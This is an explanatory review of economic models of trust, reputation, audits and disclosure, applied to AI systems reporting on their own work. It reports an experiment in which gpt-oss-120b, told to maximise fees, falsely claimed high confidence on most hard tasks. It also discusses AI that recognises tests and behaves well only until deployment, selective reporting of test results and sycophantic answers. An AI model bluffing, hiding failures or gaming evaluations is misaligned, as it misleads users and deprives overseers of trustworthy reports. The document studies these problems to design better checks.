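In the last round, the agent has no future reputation to protect, so whether the user should trust a high report depends on what she already believes. Delegating an easy task gains her 0.25 compared with doing it herself, and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45. She should therefore delegate after a high report only if easy tasks outnumber hard ones among such reports by at least 0.45/0.25, or 1.8 to 1. Suppose she believes there is a 50% chance that the task is easy and a 50% chance that the agent is strategic. Half of all tasks are then easy and produce high reports, and another quarter are hard but produce high reports because the agent is strategic. The ratio is 2 to 1, slightly above the threshold, so she should delegate.

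Arghal and colleagues divide her possible beliefs into four regions:

- In the region of conditional trust, she delegates after a high report and refuses after a low one. Every strategic agent then reports high confidence.
- In the region of blind trust, which lies inside the first, there is also an equilibrium in which she delegates whatever the agent reports. She must think it very likely to be able but not too likely to be honest, since a low report from an honest agent would be a good reason to refuse. If she is 90% sure of its ability, her belief in its honesty can be at most 61%.
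- In the region of distrust, she never delegates, and it makes no difference what the agent reports.
- On the boundary between trust and distrust, she is indifferent after a high report and may delegate with any probability.

The more confident a user is in the agent's ability, the less confident she needs to be in its honesty. If she gives the agent a 10% chance of being able, she must be about 80% sure that it is honest before she acts on a high report. If she gives it a 50% chance, she needs to be 44% sure. Above 74%, she would delegate even to an agent she knew to be strategic, although she would then learn nothing from its report.

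### Why honest reporting unravels

If the user expected every agent to report truthfully, she would take a high report as proof that the task was easy. She would attribute any failure to the 15% of easy tasks that fail anyway, and would not think less of the agent's honesty or ability. An agent with a hard task could therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and fail without harming its reputation.

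A strategic agent that admitted the task is hard would lose the fee and look less able. A truthful low report lowers the user's belief in its ability from 50% to 20%, while a high report raises it to 80%. If the user expects every agent to be honest, strategic agents therefore have a reason to lie, so that expectation cannot be part of an equilibrium.

Arghal and colleagues prove this for a two-round game. They exclude final-round equilibria when another equilibrium would be better for both sides. Without that restriction, truthful reporting can survive, but only where the agent is exactly indifferent between its two reports. The proof also assumes that the user can't see the agent's own estimate. If a log showed the user that the agent had put its chances of success at 15%, the user would no longer mistake a failed bluff for bad luck.

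How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure. If the user is 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is able, she still considers it 75% likely to be honest after a high report is followed by failure, so she keeps delegating. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future. If she is only 50% sure of each, one failure would end the delegation. In that case, an agent that gives the first round less than 46% of the total weight bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It cannot stop completely, because if no agent bluffed, the user would again excuse every failure.

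The opposite distortion, low confidence on an easy task, occurs in equilibrium only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. It requires her to treat a low-confidence report as at least as good a sign as a high-confidence one, which makes no sense if most agents report honestly.

### A language model in the agent's place

To see whether an AI would behave this way, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they explained the game and gave the model the user's current beliefs and its own true chance of success, so a false report could not come from poor self-knowledge. They also described the model as strategic and able, and told it to maximise its total payoff. They combined 25 pairs of user beliefs with four weights on the first round. For each combination, they asked the model 20 times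 about an easy task and 20 times about a hard one. All but one of the 4,000 answers were valid.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It lied less than the theory predicts. When the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time.

This restraint seems to have come from pessimistic predictions about the user. In situations where she was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also reasoned that a failure could ruin its reputation in cases where that was impossible. When it calculated different payoffs for the two reports, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95% of the time.

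These rates measure how often the model bluffs when instructed to maximise fees, not how often deployed agents bluff. They also vary with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across five versions. The headline result comes from the version with the lowest rate.

A second test used multiple-choice mathematics questions and left the model to judge its own chances. It answered each question twice, once on its own and once inside the game, giving 1,088 pairs of answers:

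| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Share of answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Share right when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The game made the model's confidence much less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy also fell, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers, or removed the instruction to reason.

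### What the false confidence costs

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose under the 56% rule. They measured the gains from delegation as the difference between having a perfectly honest agent and having none. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, loses 68% of those gains. Information that the reports no longer carry accounts for 71% of that loss, and exploitation accounts for the rest. She could avoid the exploitation if she knew how often strategic agents bluff. That would raise the share of the gains she keeps from 32% to about 52%, but further scepticism would not recover the remainder.

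Suppose that, in a single round, half of all tasks are easy and the user knows that the agent is strategic and follows the measured rule. About 64% of the agent's high reports are then true, but a task with a high report has only a 59.6% chance of success. The user needs a 60% chance, so she does best to refuse all such tasks. She discounts the reports correctly but still loses the benefit of the true ones. A naive user would keep delegating and end up marginally worse off than if she had never used the agent.

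The share of the loss that comes from missing information grows with the user's trust in the agent. It is 59% when she thinks the agent is 10% likely to be honest, and 95% when she thinks it is 90% likely. A trusting user gains little from knowing the bluffing rate, because she would delegate after most high reports anyway.

The user in these calculations is a formula that applies Bayes' rule, not a person. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents would always report high confidence in the second round. They also applied the able agent's rule to less able agents. In a smaller test under another version of the prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it was less able, so the 68% is probably somewhat too high.

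The naive user loses less when more of the agents are able. If all agents are strategic and none is able, she loses 562% of the potential gains, which leaves her far worse off than with no agent. If all are able, she still loses 36%. She breaks even when 64% of them are able.

### How distrust sustains itself

Once the user is in the region of distrust, she never delegates, so she never sees another outcome. An honest and able agent then has no way to show that it is one. In the earlier example, an engineer who refused to deploy code because of two false "safe" reports would be in the same position unless she could test the code some other way.

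This trap arises partly from the assumption that the user looks only one task ahead. Suppose she puts ability at 50% and honesty at 40%, and strategic agents always report high confidence. A task with a high report then has a 58.75% chance of success, so she would lose only 0.0125 on average by delegating it. If it succeeded, she would trust the agent again and could expect to gain 0.054 from the next task. Allowing for the chance that the first task fails, the expected gain from trying is 0.032, more than twice the expected loss. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a forward-looking user would experiment. She might reasonably decide not to if a failure would do serious harm.

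In *The Reputation Trap* (Levine 2021), distrust also takes away the sender's reason to improve. The sender is a long-lived supplier that decides in each round whether to make a costly effort, while a new customer decides whether to buy. The customer benefits from buying only if the supplier makes the effort. If she buys, the next customer learns whether the supplier made the effort, but otherwise the next customer is less likely to find out.

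Suppose a sale is worth 1 to the supplier, effort costs 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.9. Levine measures payoffs as averages per round, so one round of effort costs (1 − 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.06. If the next customer hears about the effort, the supplier can go on earning 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 after discounting. A supplier with customers can be sure they will hear, so effort is worthwhile. A supplier without customers needs at least a one-in-six chance of being noticed. If the chance is only one in ten, it makes no effort, and its bad reputation is accurate.

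Two suppliers with identical costs and motives can therefore behave in opposite ways because of something that happened long ago. Levine assumes that each supplier is occasionally replaced, and that the replacement is, rarely, one that always makes the effort or one that never does. A single supplier that never makes the effort can leave its ordinary successors in the trap for generations, until one arrives that makes the effort regardless of the reward. A lack of reports also hurts these successors, because a customer who hears nothing can infer that the previous customer stayed away.

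With these numbers, the trap is the only equilibrium. Levine assumes that customers do not know the date, which rules out one escape, where everyone agrees that the supplier will make an effort and customers will return on a certain date. For AI systems, the effort could be the money a developer spends to make a model's reports more accurate. If users have stopped reading the reports, few of them will notice the improvement. The more often someone checks anyway, the smaller the range of costs over which the trap exists.

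### Honest advisers who try not to look biased

Suspicion can also distort the reports of a sender that wants the receiver to decide well. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she reports this, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She cares only about good policy, but she may recommend affirmative action so that the policy maker will trust her later advice. The policy maker knows this and so learns little from her recommendation.

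In Morris's model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser receives a signal that is usually right. The decision maker wants to choose a number as close to the truth as possible. A good adviser wants the same thing, but a biased one always wants a higher number. After each decision, everyone sees the truth, and the decision maker revises his opinion of the adviser before a second and final round.

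Suppose an adviser receives signals that are right 90% of the time and is 50% likely to be good. The decision maker expects a good adviser to be truthful and a biased one always to report 1. If the adviser correctly reports 1, her reputation still falls from 50% to 47%, because biased advisers send that report more often. If she reports 0, her reputation rises to 100%, even if she is wrong. Morris shows that reporting 1 lowers the adviser's reputation in every equilibrium where first-round reports carry information.

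A good adviser who has seen a 1 can therefore buy credibility by reporting 0. The price is a bad decision today, so she does it only if the next decision matters much more. Her temptation depends heavily on how suspicious the decision maker already is:

| Chance that the adviser is good | Number chosen after a report of 1 | Lying pays if the next decision matters more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
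| 90% | 0.83 | 96 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 8 |

If the decision maker knew the adviser was good, he would choose 0.9 after a report of 1. The middle column shows the usual discount on true reports. The last column shows a second loss. A good adviser under heavy suspicion starts to lie at much lower stakes than a trusted one.

If the good adviser cares enough about the future, the reports carry no information at all. She reports 0 to distinguish herself from biased advisers. The more readily she does so, the more strongly a report of 1 suggests bias, until even the biased adviser has no reason to send it and the two can no longer be told apart.

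An AI suspected of favouring deployment could do the same by calling some safe code unsafe. The engineer would then reject good code, and a warning would no longer prove, as it did in the first example, that the AI was honest. The AI would have to act as if it wanted people to heed its later reports, and training may or may not produce that behaviour. An AI trained only to get each report right would have no reason to mislabel safe code.

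Morris weighs this harm against two benefits of paying attention to reputation: biased advisers moderate their advice, and the decision maker learns who is biased. Any of the three effects can dominate. Pavesi and Scotti (2019), in *Good Lies*, find a related trade-off when the adviser's skill and integrity are both in doubt. The decision maker can learn about skill when everyone tells the truth, but he learns about bias only if someone lies. Truthful advice can therefore improve his current decision but leave him with a worse adviser later. This result holds when biased advisers do most of the lying.

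### How far future credibility can replace a promise

Many of these problems would disappear if a sender could commit to a reporting policy. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) ask how far a sender's wish to be believed in future can substitute for that commitment. Their example is a construction firm that wants a mayor to approve its projects, a third of which are good. The mayor gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 1 by approving a bad one. The firm gains 1 from any approval.

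If the firm could commit to a policy in advance, it would recommend all the good projects and half the bad ones. Each recommendation would be 50% likely to be right, just enough for the mayor to follow it. The firm would win approval for two thirds of its projects, and the mayor would gain nothing on average. If the firm couldn't commit and there were only one project to decide, the mayor would ignore the firm.

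Suppose the firm now proposes a new project to each of a long series of mayors, who can all see its record. If it cares enough about the future, the threat of never being believed again, which Kivinen and Kuzmics doubted, can keep it honest. It then wins approval for a third of its projects.

A firm that lies about only some of its bad projects earns no more on average than if it always told the truth, even though every lie comes to light. It must find lying and honesty equally profitable when a project is bad, or it would lie about all of them or none. Future mayors therefore have to punish each lie enough to cancel the firm's gain from it. Best and Quigley call the result "trust cycles", in which receivers ignore the sender for a time after each detected lie and both sides lose. In general, future credibility can fully replace commitment only if the policy the sender would have committed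 to is honest.

The firm can avoid this problem by privately looking at a coin before each report, recommending a bad project only if the coin shows heads, and revealing the coin after the mayor has decided. Everyone can then verify that the firm kept to its policy, so no punishment is needed and the firm gets the full benefit of commitment. Cryptographers already have a digital equivalent, which fixes a value in advance and reveals it later.

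This works perfectly only if the mayors can see exactly what the firm knew. When honest mistakes are possible, Best and Quigley add a mediator, who passes on the firm's advice and judges it over a long period instead of after each error. Suppose a reviewer punishes the earlier sender, whose information is right 90% of the time, for 20 or more errors in 100 reports. An honest sender would fail about one review in 500. A sender that lied a quarter of the time would fail 99% of reviews, but one that lied 5% of the time would make about 14 errors per review and usually pass.

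An impatient sender will use up its margin for lying near the start of the review period. The mediator therefore has to hide from the receivers how far the period has run, or they would ignore the early reports. Best and Quigley compare this to eBay's seller ratings, which summarise feedback over a fixed window.

These devices restore the sender's power to persuade, but the receiver may get nothing from it. With the coin, the firm wins twice as many approvals as an honest firm would. The mayor again gains nothing, whereas honest reports would have been worth a third of a point per project.

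## Models of what makes a distrusted source believable again

After the first false "safe", the engineer in the code example is 66% sure that her AI is honest, and its next report is worth only 0.06 to her. She can look for evidence that raises the 66%, or change the situation so that 66% is enough. Most remedies that economists have modelled change the situation, by penalizing lies, asking the sender for proof, auditing some of its reports, or bringing in another sender.

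### A check that restores the value but not the trust

Suppose the engineer can run a test that costs 0.1 per program, catches 80% of unsafe code and never rejects safe code. Without the AI, she would test everything and deploy whatever passed. She would gain 0.8 from the safe code and lose 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 from the fifth of the unsafe code that passed, leaving her 0.34 after the price of the test.

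With the AI, she tests only the code that it calls safe and rejects the rest. At h = 0.66, she should expect the AI to call 41% of the unsafe code safe. The test misses a fifth of that code, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.15. She tests 88% of programs, which lowers it by another 0.09. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.56, which is 0.22 more than with the test alone.

Her opinion of the AI is still 66%, but the report now has an easier job. Before, it had to convince her to deploy code that she would otherwise have held back, which required 90% certainty. Now she would deploy any code that passes the test, and the report only has to stop some of the unsafe code that the test misses. Even a source that she half trusts can do that. Its contribution works out at 0.342h, which shrinks in proportion to the AI's reputation instead of vanishing at h = 0.62:

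| Reputation (h) | Report alone | Test alone | Both | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.66 (one false "safe") | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.16 (two false "safe" reports) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

These figures assume that the test is as likely to catch a flaw that an honest AI misses as any other flaw. If the test missed all of those flaws but still caught 80% overall, the total at h = 0.66 would be 0.47 and the report would add only 0.13. The figures also assume that the AI raises no false alarms, whereas Morris's adviser might raise them to look unbiased.

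### Signals that only an honest sender can afford

A sender can also try to show which type it is. Spence (1973) asked in *Job Market Signaling* how employers can learn anything from applicants who all want to seem productive. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate claims, and in Spence's model the cost of a signal replaces that reputation. An AI that has lost its reputation is in a similar position.

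In Spence's example, workers in one group each produce 1 and workers in another each produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it doesn't raise anyone's productivity. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, meeting it would cost less productive workers 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1, so they don't get the education. More productive workers do, because the same raise costs them only 0.75. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups.

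Education works as a signal only because it costs the more productive workers less. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Signaling can also leave both groups worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody can signal, everyone earns 1.5. When the requirement is 1.5 units of education, the productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for it and the others earn 1.

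A free apology fails Spence's test. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, model a firm that has let a customer down and apologises if the business this saves is worth more than the apology costs. When apologies are free, trustworthy and untrustworthy firms all apologise, so the customer learns nothing from hearing one. A language model can write an apology for almost nothing, whether the model is honest or strategic.

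An apology can carry information in this model if it costs good firms less, if good firms have more to gain from keeping the customer, or if good and bad firms fail in different circumstances. For repeat customers, Halperin and colleagues think the most likely of these is that good firms have more to gain, because a bad firm will eventually lose the customer anyway. Even then, an apology has little effect if the customer is already nearly certain whether the firm is good or bad.

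Words can put the speaker at risk if they include a promise. In one version of the model, a firm that apologises accepts that the customer will leave after the next failure. In the code example, the engineer would drop the AI after one more false "safe". An honest AI, which makes that mistake on 2% of projects, would last for about 50 more projects on average, while the strategic AI, which gives a false "safe" on 20%, would last for about five. The promise is therefore much more attractive to an honest AI. A strategic AI could make the promise and start reporting honestly, but that would suit the engineer equally well for as long as the honest reporting lasted.

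Compensation is the more direct way to make an apology costly. *Relationship Value Promotes Costly Apology* describes the theory that large enough compensation cancels the offender's gain, so someone who was only after the gain would not pay it. Imada et al. (2023), in *Trivial apology*, state that the apology must cost more than the offender gained from the offence. If a lie gains 5, compensation of 6 makes repeatedly lying and apologising unprofitable, but only if every lie is detected. A sender caught once in every four lies gains 20 for each apology, so the compensation would have to exceed 20.

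### A bond paid in advance

A sender can also commit to compensation before anything goes wrong. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller whose product's quality nobody can verify, even after the sale. Buyers can still see whether the product breaks down, and bad products break down more often, so a warranty against breakdowns can substitute for a guarantee of quality. If the seller offers less than full cover, rational, risk-averse buyers conclude that it is trying to mislead them. Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with these buyers again, so the result does not depend on reputation.

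The engineer could ask the AI's developer for a bond of 9, which she keeps if code the AI called safe turns out to be unsafe. Unsafe code would then leave her with 0 instead of −9, and following the AI's reports would bring her 0.8 per project however little she trusted the AI. If the developer gains 5 from each deployment, lying would cost it more than it gains. The developer of an honest AI would also lose some bonds, because about 2.4% of the AI's "safe" reports are wrong, but this would cost it only 0.22 per "safe" report.

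The bond does not work if the developer cannot pay, if people can dispute what caused a failure, or if money cannot make up for the harm. It also removes the engineer's reason to test the code, which matters if a failure would harm other people. A penalty on the developer changes the reports only if the developer can make the model more honest.

### When lying is costly but still possible

The costs of lying are often too small to prevent it altogether. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such costs to Crawford and Sobel's model. They may come from random audits, the work of falsifying a record, or a dislike of lying, and each further increase in exaggeration costs more than the last.

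Suppose the official who wants 0.1 more than the right budget dislikes squared exaggerations as much as squared departures from the budget it wants. Even if the minister corrects for the exaggeration, a slightly higher claim still produces a slightly higher budget. The official's gain from raising the claim slightly is proportional to b, the extra amount it wants. Its loss is proportional to the current exaggeration times k, the weight on lying. The gain and loss are equal when the exaggeration reaches b/k, which is 0.1 here because k is 1.

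The minister can therefore subtract the exaggeration and recover the exact figure for most projects. In this example, he cannot distinguish between officials whose right figure is above about 0.86, because they run out of room to exaggerate and all claim the maximum. He still keeps more than 99% of the value of a fully revealing report, compared with 63% when lying carries no penalty. With a penalty ten times as high, the exaggeration falls to about 0.01 and he can recover every figure below about 0.98.

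An official who suddenly reported the plain truth would do worse, because the minister would expect exaggeration and still subtract 0.1. A cost of lying can therefore make reports highly informative without making them true. The correction works because the minister knows b and k, but someone who has just caught an AI in a lie usually doesn't know how much it gains from lying or what holds it back. That situation is closer to Pei's model, in which lying costs are private and the reports can be worthless.

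*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) instead attaches the cost to the false belief that a message creates. A lie that nobody believes then has no cost, so this aversion to deceiving gives little protection to a receiver who has stopped believing the sender. In the paper's example, the favourable state has a probability of one third, and the sender gains 1 if the receiver acts as if it holds. If shifting the receiver's belief from 0 to 1 also costs the sender 1, a lie brings no net gain and the sender can report the truth.

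A sender's stronger aversion to deception can make the receiver worse off. The sender would most like to promise the policy of Best and Quigley's construction firm, which is to recommend all the good cases and half the bad ones. Receivers who know the policy are not deceived by it. When the penalty for deception equals the shift in the receiver's belief, the sender won't keep to the policy, because an extra false recommendation raises the belief from 0 to 0.5, a penalty of only 0.5, and gains the sender 1. If the penalty is twice as high, the sender can keep to the policy, and the receiver no longer gains anything from the advice.

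### Hard evidence and suspicious silence

Some claims, such as those backed by a machine-checked proof, are equally convincing whoever makes them. Suppose a proof exists for half of the safe code and the AI can pass it on. The engineer can deploy the proven code and gain 0.4 per project, even if she is certain that the AI is strategic. A third of the remaining code is unsafe, compared with a fifth of all the code.

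She can learn from missing evidence too. Grossman illustrates this with a seller who cannot lie about how many apples are in a box but can say as little as he likes. The box might hold anything from 0 to 100. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. The sender with the best evidence shows it, which lowers what people expect of those who stay silent. The sender with the next-best evidence then does better by showing it too, and so on down to the worst.

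*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold them but not misreport them. The buyer's best response is extreme scepticism. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which forces the salesman to disclose everything. Unlike the threat never to believe a liar again, this scepticism doesn't require a grudge or repeated dealings, because it is the correct inference from the salesman's silence.

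Milgrom points out that this rests on a demanding assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move their firm's share price. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) describes the model that came from this work as one in which the sender has evidence only with some probability. Silence may then be innocent, so a sender with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no evidence.

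Suppose a system's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, half of all systems have a test result to show, and those with results below 41 withhold them. Out of 100 systems, 50 are silent because they have no result, and their scores average 50. Another 21 are silent because they are withholding results that average 21. The average for the whole silent group is 41, so a system does better to show its result only if that result is above 41.

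The more likely a sender is to have evidence, the less it can hide. If 90% of systems have results, only scores below 24 stay hidden, and at 99% only those below 9. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes Grossman's and Milgrom's result as the limit of this process, reached when everyone knows that the sender has evidence. But this penalizes the few systems that really have no results. At 90%, they get a rating of 24, although their true scores average 50.

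A receiver can learn more from a source's silence by finding out what evidence exists. For example, an engineer could require the AI to run a fixed set of tests and have the computer record that each one ran. If the AI's report then left out a result, she would know the AI had withheld it. The AI must not be able to edit this record, since a log it writes itself is no more trustworthy than its other reports.

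*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar arrangement for outside evaluators who assess AI developers. A contract could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Outsiders would at least know that there was something to publish, but the disclosure could falsely reassure them if they took participation itself as a good sign. Developers may also have legitimate reasons to withhold findings, such as security, so outsiders could not be sure that withheld findings were unfavourable, as in Dye's model.

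Evidence can also mislead when there is more of it than the reader can examine. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose an AI runs twenty tests whose scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and shows an engineer the best three. Those three will average about 90, even though all twenty will average about 50. Checking the three scores would not reveal the problem, because they are genuine, so she also has to ask how many tests the AI ran.

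A sender that can hide failures may also choose worse projects. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent picks between a project that is certain to yield 4 and one that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. The agent wants an observer to believe the result is high, and has a 50% chance of being able to prove what it is. If the observer expects the safe project, he takes silence to mean that the result is 4. The agent can then secretly choose the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0, so that the observer's estimate averages 4.5. In equilibrium, the observer anticipates this and isn't fooled, but the agent still chooses the risky project and gets credit for its true average of 3, which is less than the 4 the safe project would have yielded.

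### How often to audit

Where proof is unavailable or expensive, a receiver can check a random sample of reports. Let g be the sender's gain from a lie, p the chance that an audit exposes it, and F the penalty if it does. The sender gets g for certain and pays F with probability p, so lying brings it g − pF on average. To deter the lie, the receiver needs

pF > g, or p > g/F.

If a successful lie gains the source 5 and the penalty for being caught is 50, the chance of detection must be above 10% to deter lying. If every audit finds the truth, the receiver must audit just over one report in ten. If audits catch only 80% of lies, she must audit more than 12.5% of reports. If exposure also takes away the gain from the lie, the required chance of detection falls to 5/55, or about 9%.

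A larger penalty can replace frequent audits, but only up to what the sender can lose. If the sender can lose at most 4, but gains 5 from a lie and keeps that gain when caught, it comes out ahead by lying even when the receiver audits every report.

Loss of reputation is often the only penalty available for a lie. In the earlier model of permanent disbelief, a sender that gained v = 1 per round from being believed lost a total of dv/(1 − d) after a lie. At a discount factor d of 0.98 this loss is 49, so an audit rate slightly above 10% would deter a lie worth 5. Once the receiver has stopped listening, v is zero, so there is no reputational penalty and no audit rate can deter a lie by itself. At h = 0.66 the engineer's AI can still be penalized, because another false "safe" would end the deployments. At h = 0.16 the engineer ignores its reports, so audits need to carry a different penalty,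 such as a forfeited bond, a refund or a fine for the developer.

The penalty should also depend on why the report was false. If the engineer imposes a penalty of 50 for every false "safe" that she finds, an honest AI is penalized for its mistakes. At a 10% audit rate, the penalty averages only 0.12 per "safe" report in the code example, but on harder tasks it could lead an honest AI to call everything unsafe. A work log that distinguishes lies from mistakes would let her punish only the lies.

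The sender must not be able to tell which reports will be audited. Suppose the engineer audits 10% of reports, but the AI recognises half of the audits and tells the truth in those. She then audits only about 5% of the reports that look ordinary to the AI. The expected penalty for a lie in one of these is 2.6, well below the gain of 5. She would have to raise the overall audit rate to more than 18% to deter lying.

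The same difficulty affects tests that developers run before release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluator who tests a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy it. The AI's payoff is 0 if it is not deployed and 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment. An AI that could recognise the test would behave well until the test ended, so passing would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. In a well-designed test, the AI cannot tell testing from real use, so a deployed AI cannot remember having finished the test.

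An auditor whose audits deter every lie never catches one, so she may stop auditing to save money. Suppose an audit costs her 1 and catching a lie saves her 20. Auditing a report is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 5% chance that it is a lie. If she doesn't commit to a fixed audit rate, in equilibrium she checks 10% of reports and the sender lies in 5% of them, because at those rates neither side gains by changing its rate. Doubling the penalty for a detected lie to 100 would halve the audit rate but leave the rate of lying at 5%. To stop the lying at the original penalty, she has to commit to auditing more than 10% of reports and keep paying for audits that find nothing.

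### Asking a second source

When two sources disagree about whether a program is safe, the engineer has to work out which one is wrong. In the code example this is easy, because neither type of AI ever calls safe code unsafe. A warning from a second AI therefore proves that the first AI's report of "safe" was false, though not that the first AI lied.

How much a second AI helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the engineer is 66% sure of each and deploys only if both report "safe":

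| Second AI | Value of the two reports together |
|---|---|
| Type and errors independent of the first | 0.50 |
| Always the same type as the first, but with independent errors | 0.17 |
| Same type and same errors | 0.06 |

If the two AI reviewers are independent, the chance that both will call a piece of unsafe code safe is only 17%. If they are copies of one model, they are probably either both honest or both strategic. Two honest copies might still catch each other's random errors, but two strategic copies would agree on every false "safe". If the copies also make the same random errors, their agreement carries no more information than one report.

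Different AI models can fail together too, if both benefit when the engineer deploys. She does better with a second source that gains by finding fault with the first. Ben-Porath and colleagues add such a challenger to their model of an agent choosing a project. The agent still takes too much risk if it is more likely than the challenger to have evidence, and becomes too cautious if the challenger is more likely to have it. It chooses the best project when the two are equally likely.

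*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding sources can leave the receiver worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each sender may disclose less if others might do it instead. It also finds that when hiding or falsifying information is burdensome, senders encourage each other to reveal more under some conditions. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) finds that a receiver who commits in advance to a partly random response rule can make truthful reports an equilibrium among imperfectly informed senders and still get the highest possible payoff.

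### Comparing two chatbots

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ask whether a user with limited knowledge can pick the better informed of two chatbots. One has the data or tool it needs to answer a question, and the other can only make up something plausible. Each is rewarded for having its answer chosen, not for misleading the user, as when developers train models on human ratings of paired answers.

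The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The user's own estimate is off by at most e, so she can rule out any answer further than e from it. If this rules out one of the two chatbots' answers, she knows the other is right. Otherwise she considers the chatbots equally likely to be the informed one.

If she then tossed a coin, the uninformed chatbot would avoid extreme answers, because she is less likely to rule out moderate ones. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as sycophancy, since the chatbot offers what she was already inclined to accept. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she favours the more extreme answer whenever she cannot rule out either. She loses nothing by doing so, because she has no other reason to prefer one to the other. The informed chatbot then does best to tell the truth, and the uninformed one's guesses have the same distribution as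 true answers.

She identifies the truth for certain with probability 1 − e + e²/3 and picks the informed chatbot with probability 1 − e/2 + e²/6:

| Largest error in the user's own estimate (e) | Certain of the truth | Picks the informed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 79% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |

Her own knowledge therefore determines how much she learns, but even a vague idea is better than choosing at random. No other form of debate, and no promise about how she will choose, could improve her chance of picking the informed chatbot.

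The model also covers a chatbot with a bad reputation. Suppose her estimate is off by at most 0.25 and she thinks the distrusted chatbot has less than a one-in-three chance of being the informed one. She then chooses its rival whenever she cannot rule out the rival's answer. If the distrusted chatbot is the informed one, it still tells the truth, and she chooses it 75% of the time because she can usually rule out the rival's guess. She would choose it 89% of the time if the two had equal reputations. The drop would be much larger if she had no knowledge of her own.

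These results depend on exactly one of the two chatbots being better informed. Hörner and Onuchic say that their model mainly fits systems that draw on different data or tools. Two copies of the same AI system with the same tools would both be informed or both be guessing. If both were guessing, the user could rule out one answer and wrongly conclude that the other was true. The model also assumes that each chatbot's only goal is to be chosen. A chatbot that gained from a particular answer, such as "safe", might promote that answer even if doing so made it less likely to be chosen.

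## Evidence from people deceived by other people

The engineer in the code example revises her trust by Bayes' rule. Real people also get angry, forgive and misjudge evidence, so the models need testing against what people do after someone has lied to them. Most of the experiments use small sums of money, which make trust easy to measure, but this kind of trust isn't always the same as believing what someone says.

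### Two lies followed by good behaviour

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the harm done by a lie from the harm done by the bad conduct that came with it. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The researchers paid out one round chosen at random.

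The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had fixed its choices in advance. It returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants learned its choice after each round even if they had kept their money, so everyone saw the same conduct and only the handwritten messages differed. Half of the participants read a promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds, while the other half were told that the partner had chosen not to write. Before round 3, participants received a new promise, an apology, both or neither, which made eight conditions of 30 to 39 people each.

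The table shows how much the messages changed the probability that a participant would pass the money:

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in rounds 1 and 2 | +0.35 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| New promise, no earlier lies | | +0.58 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
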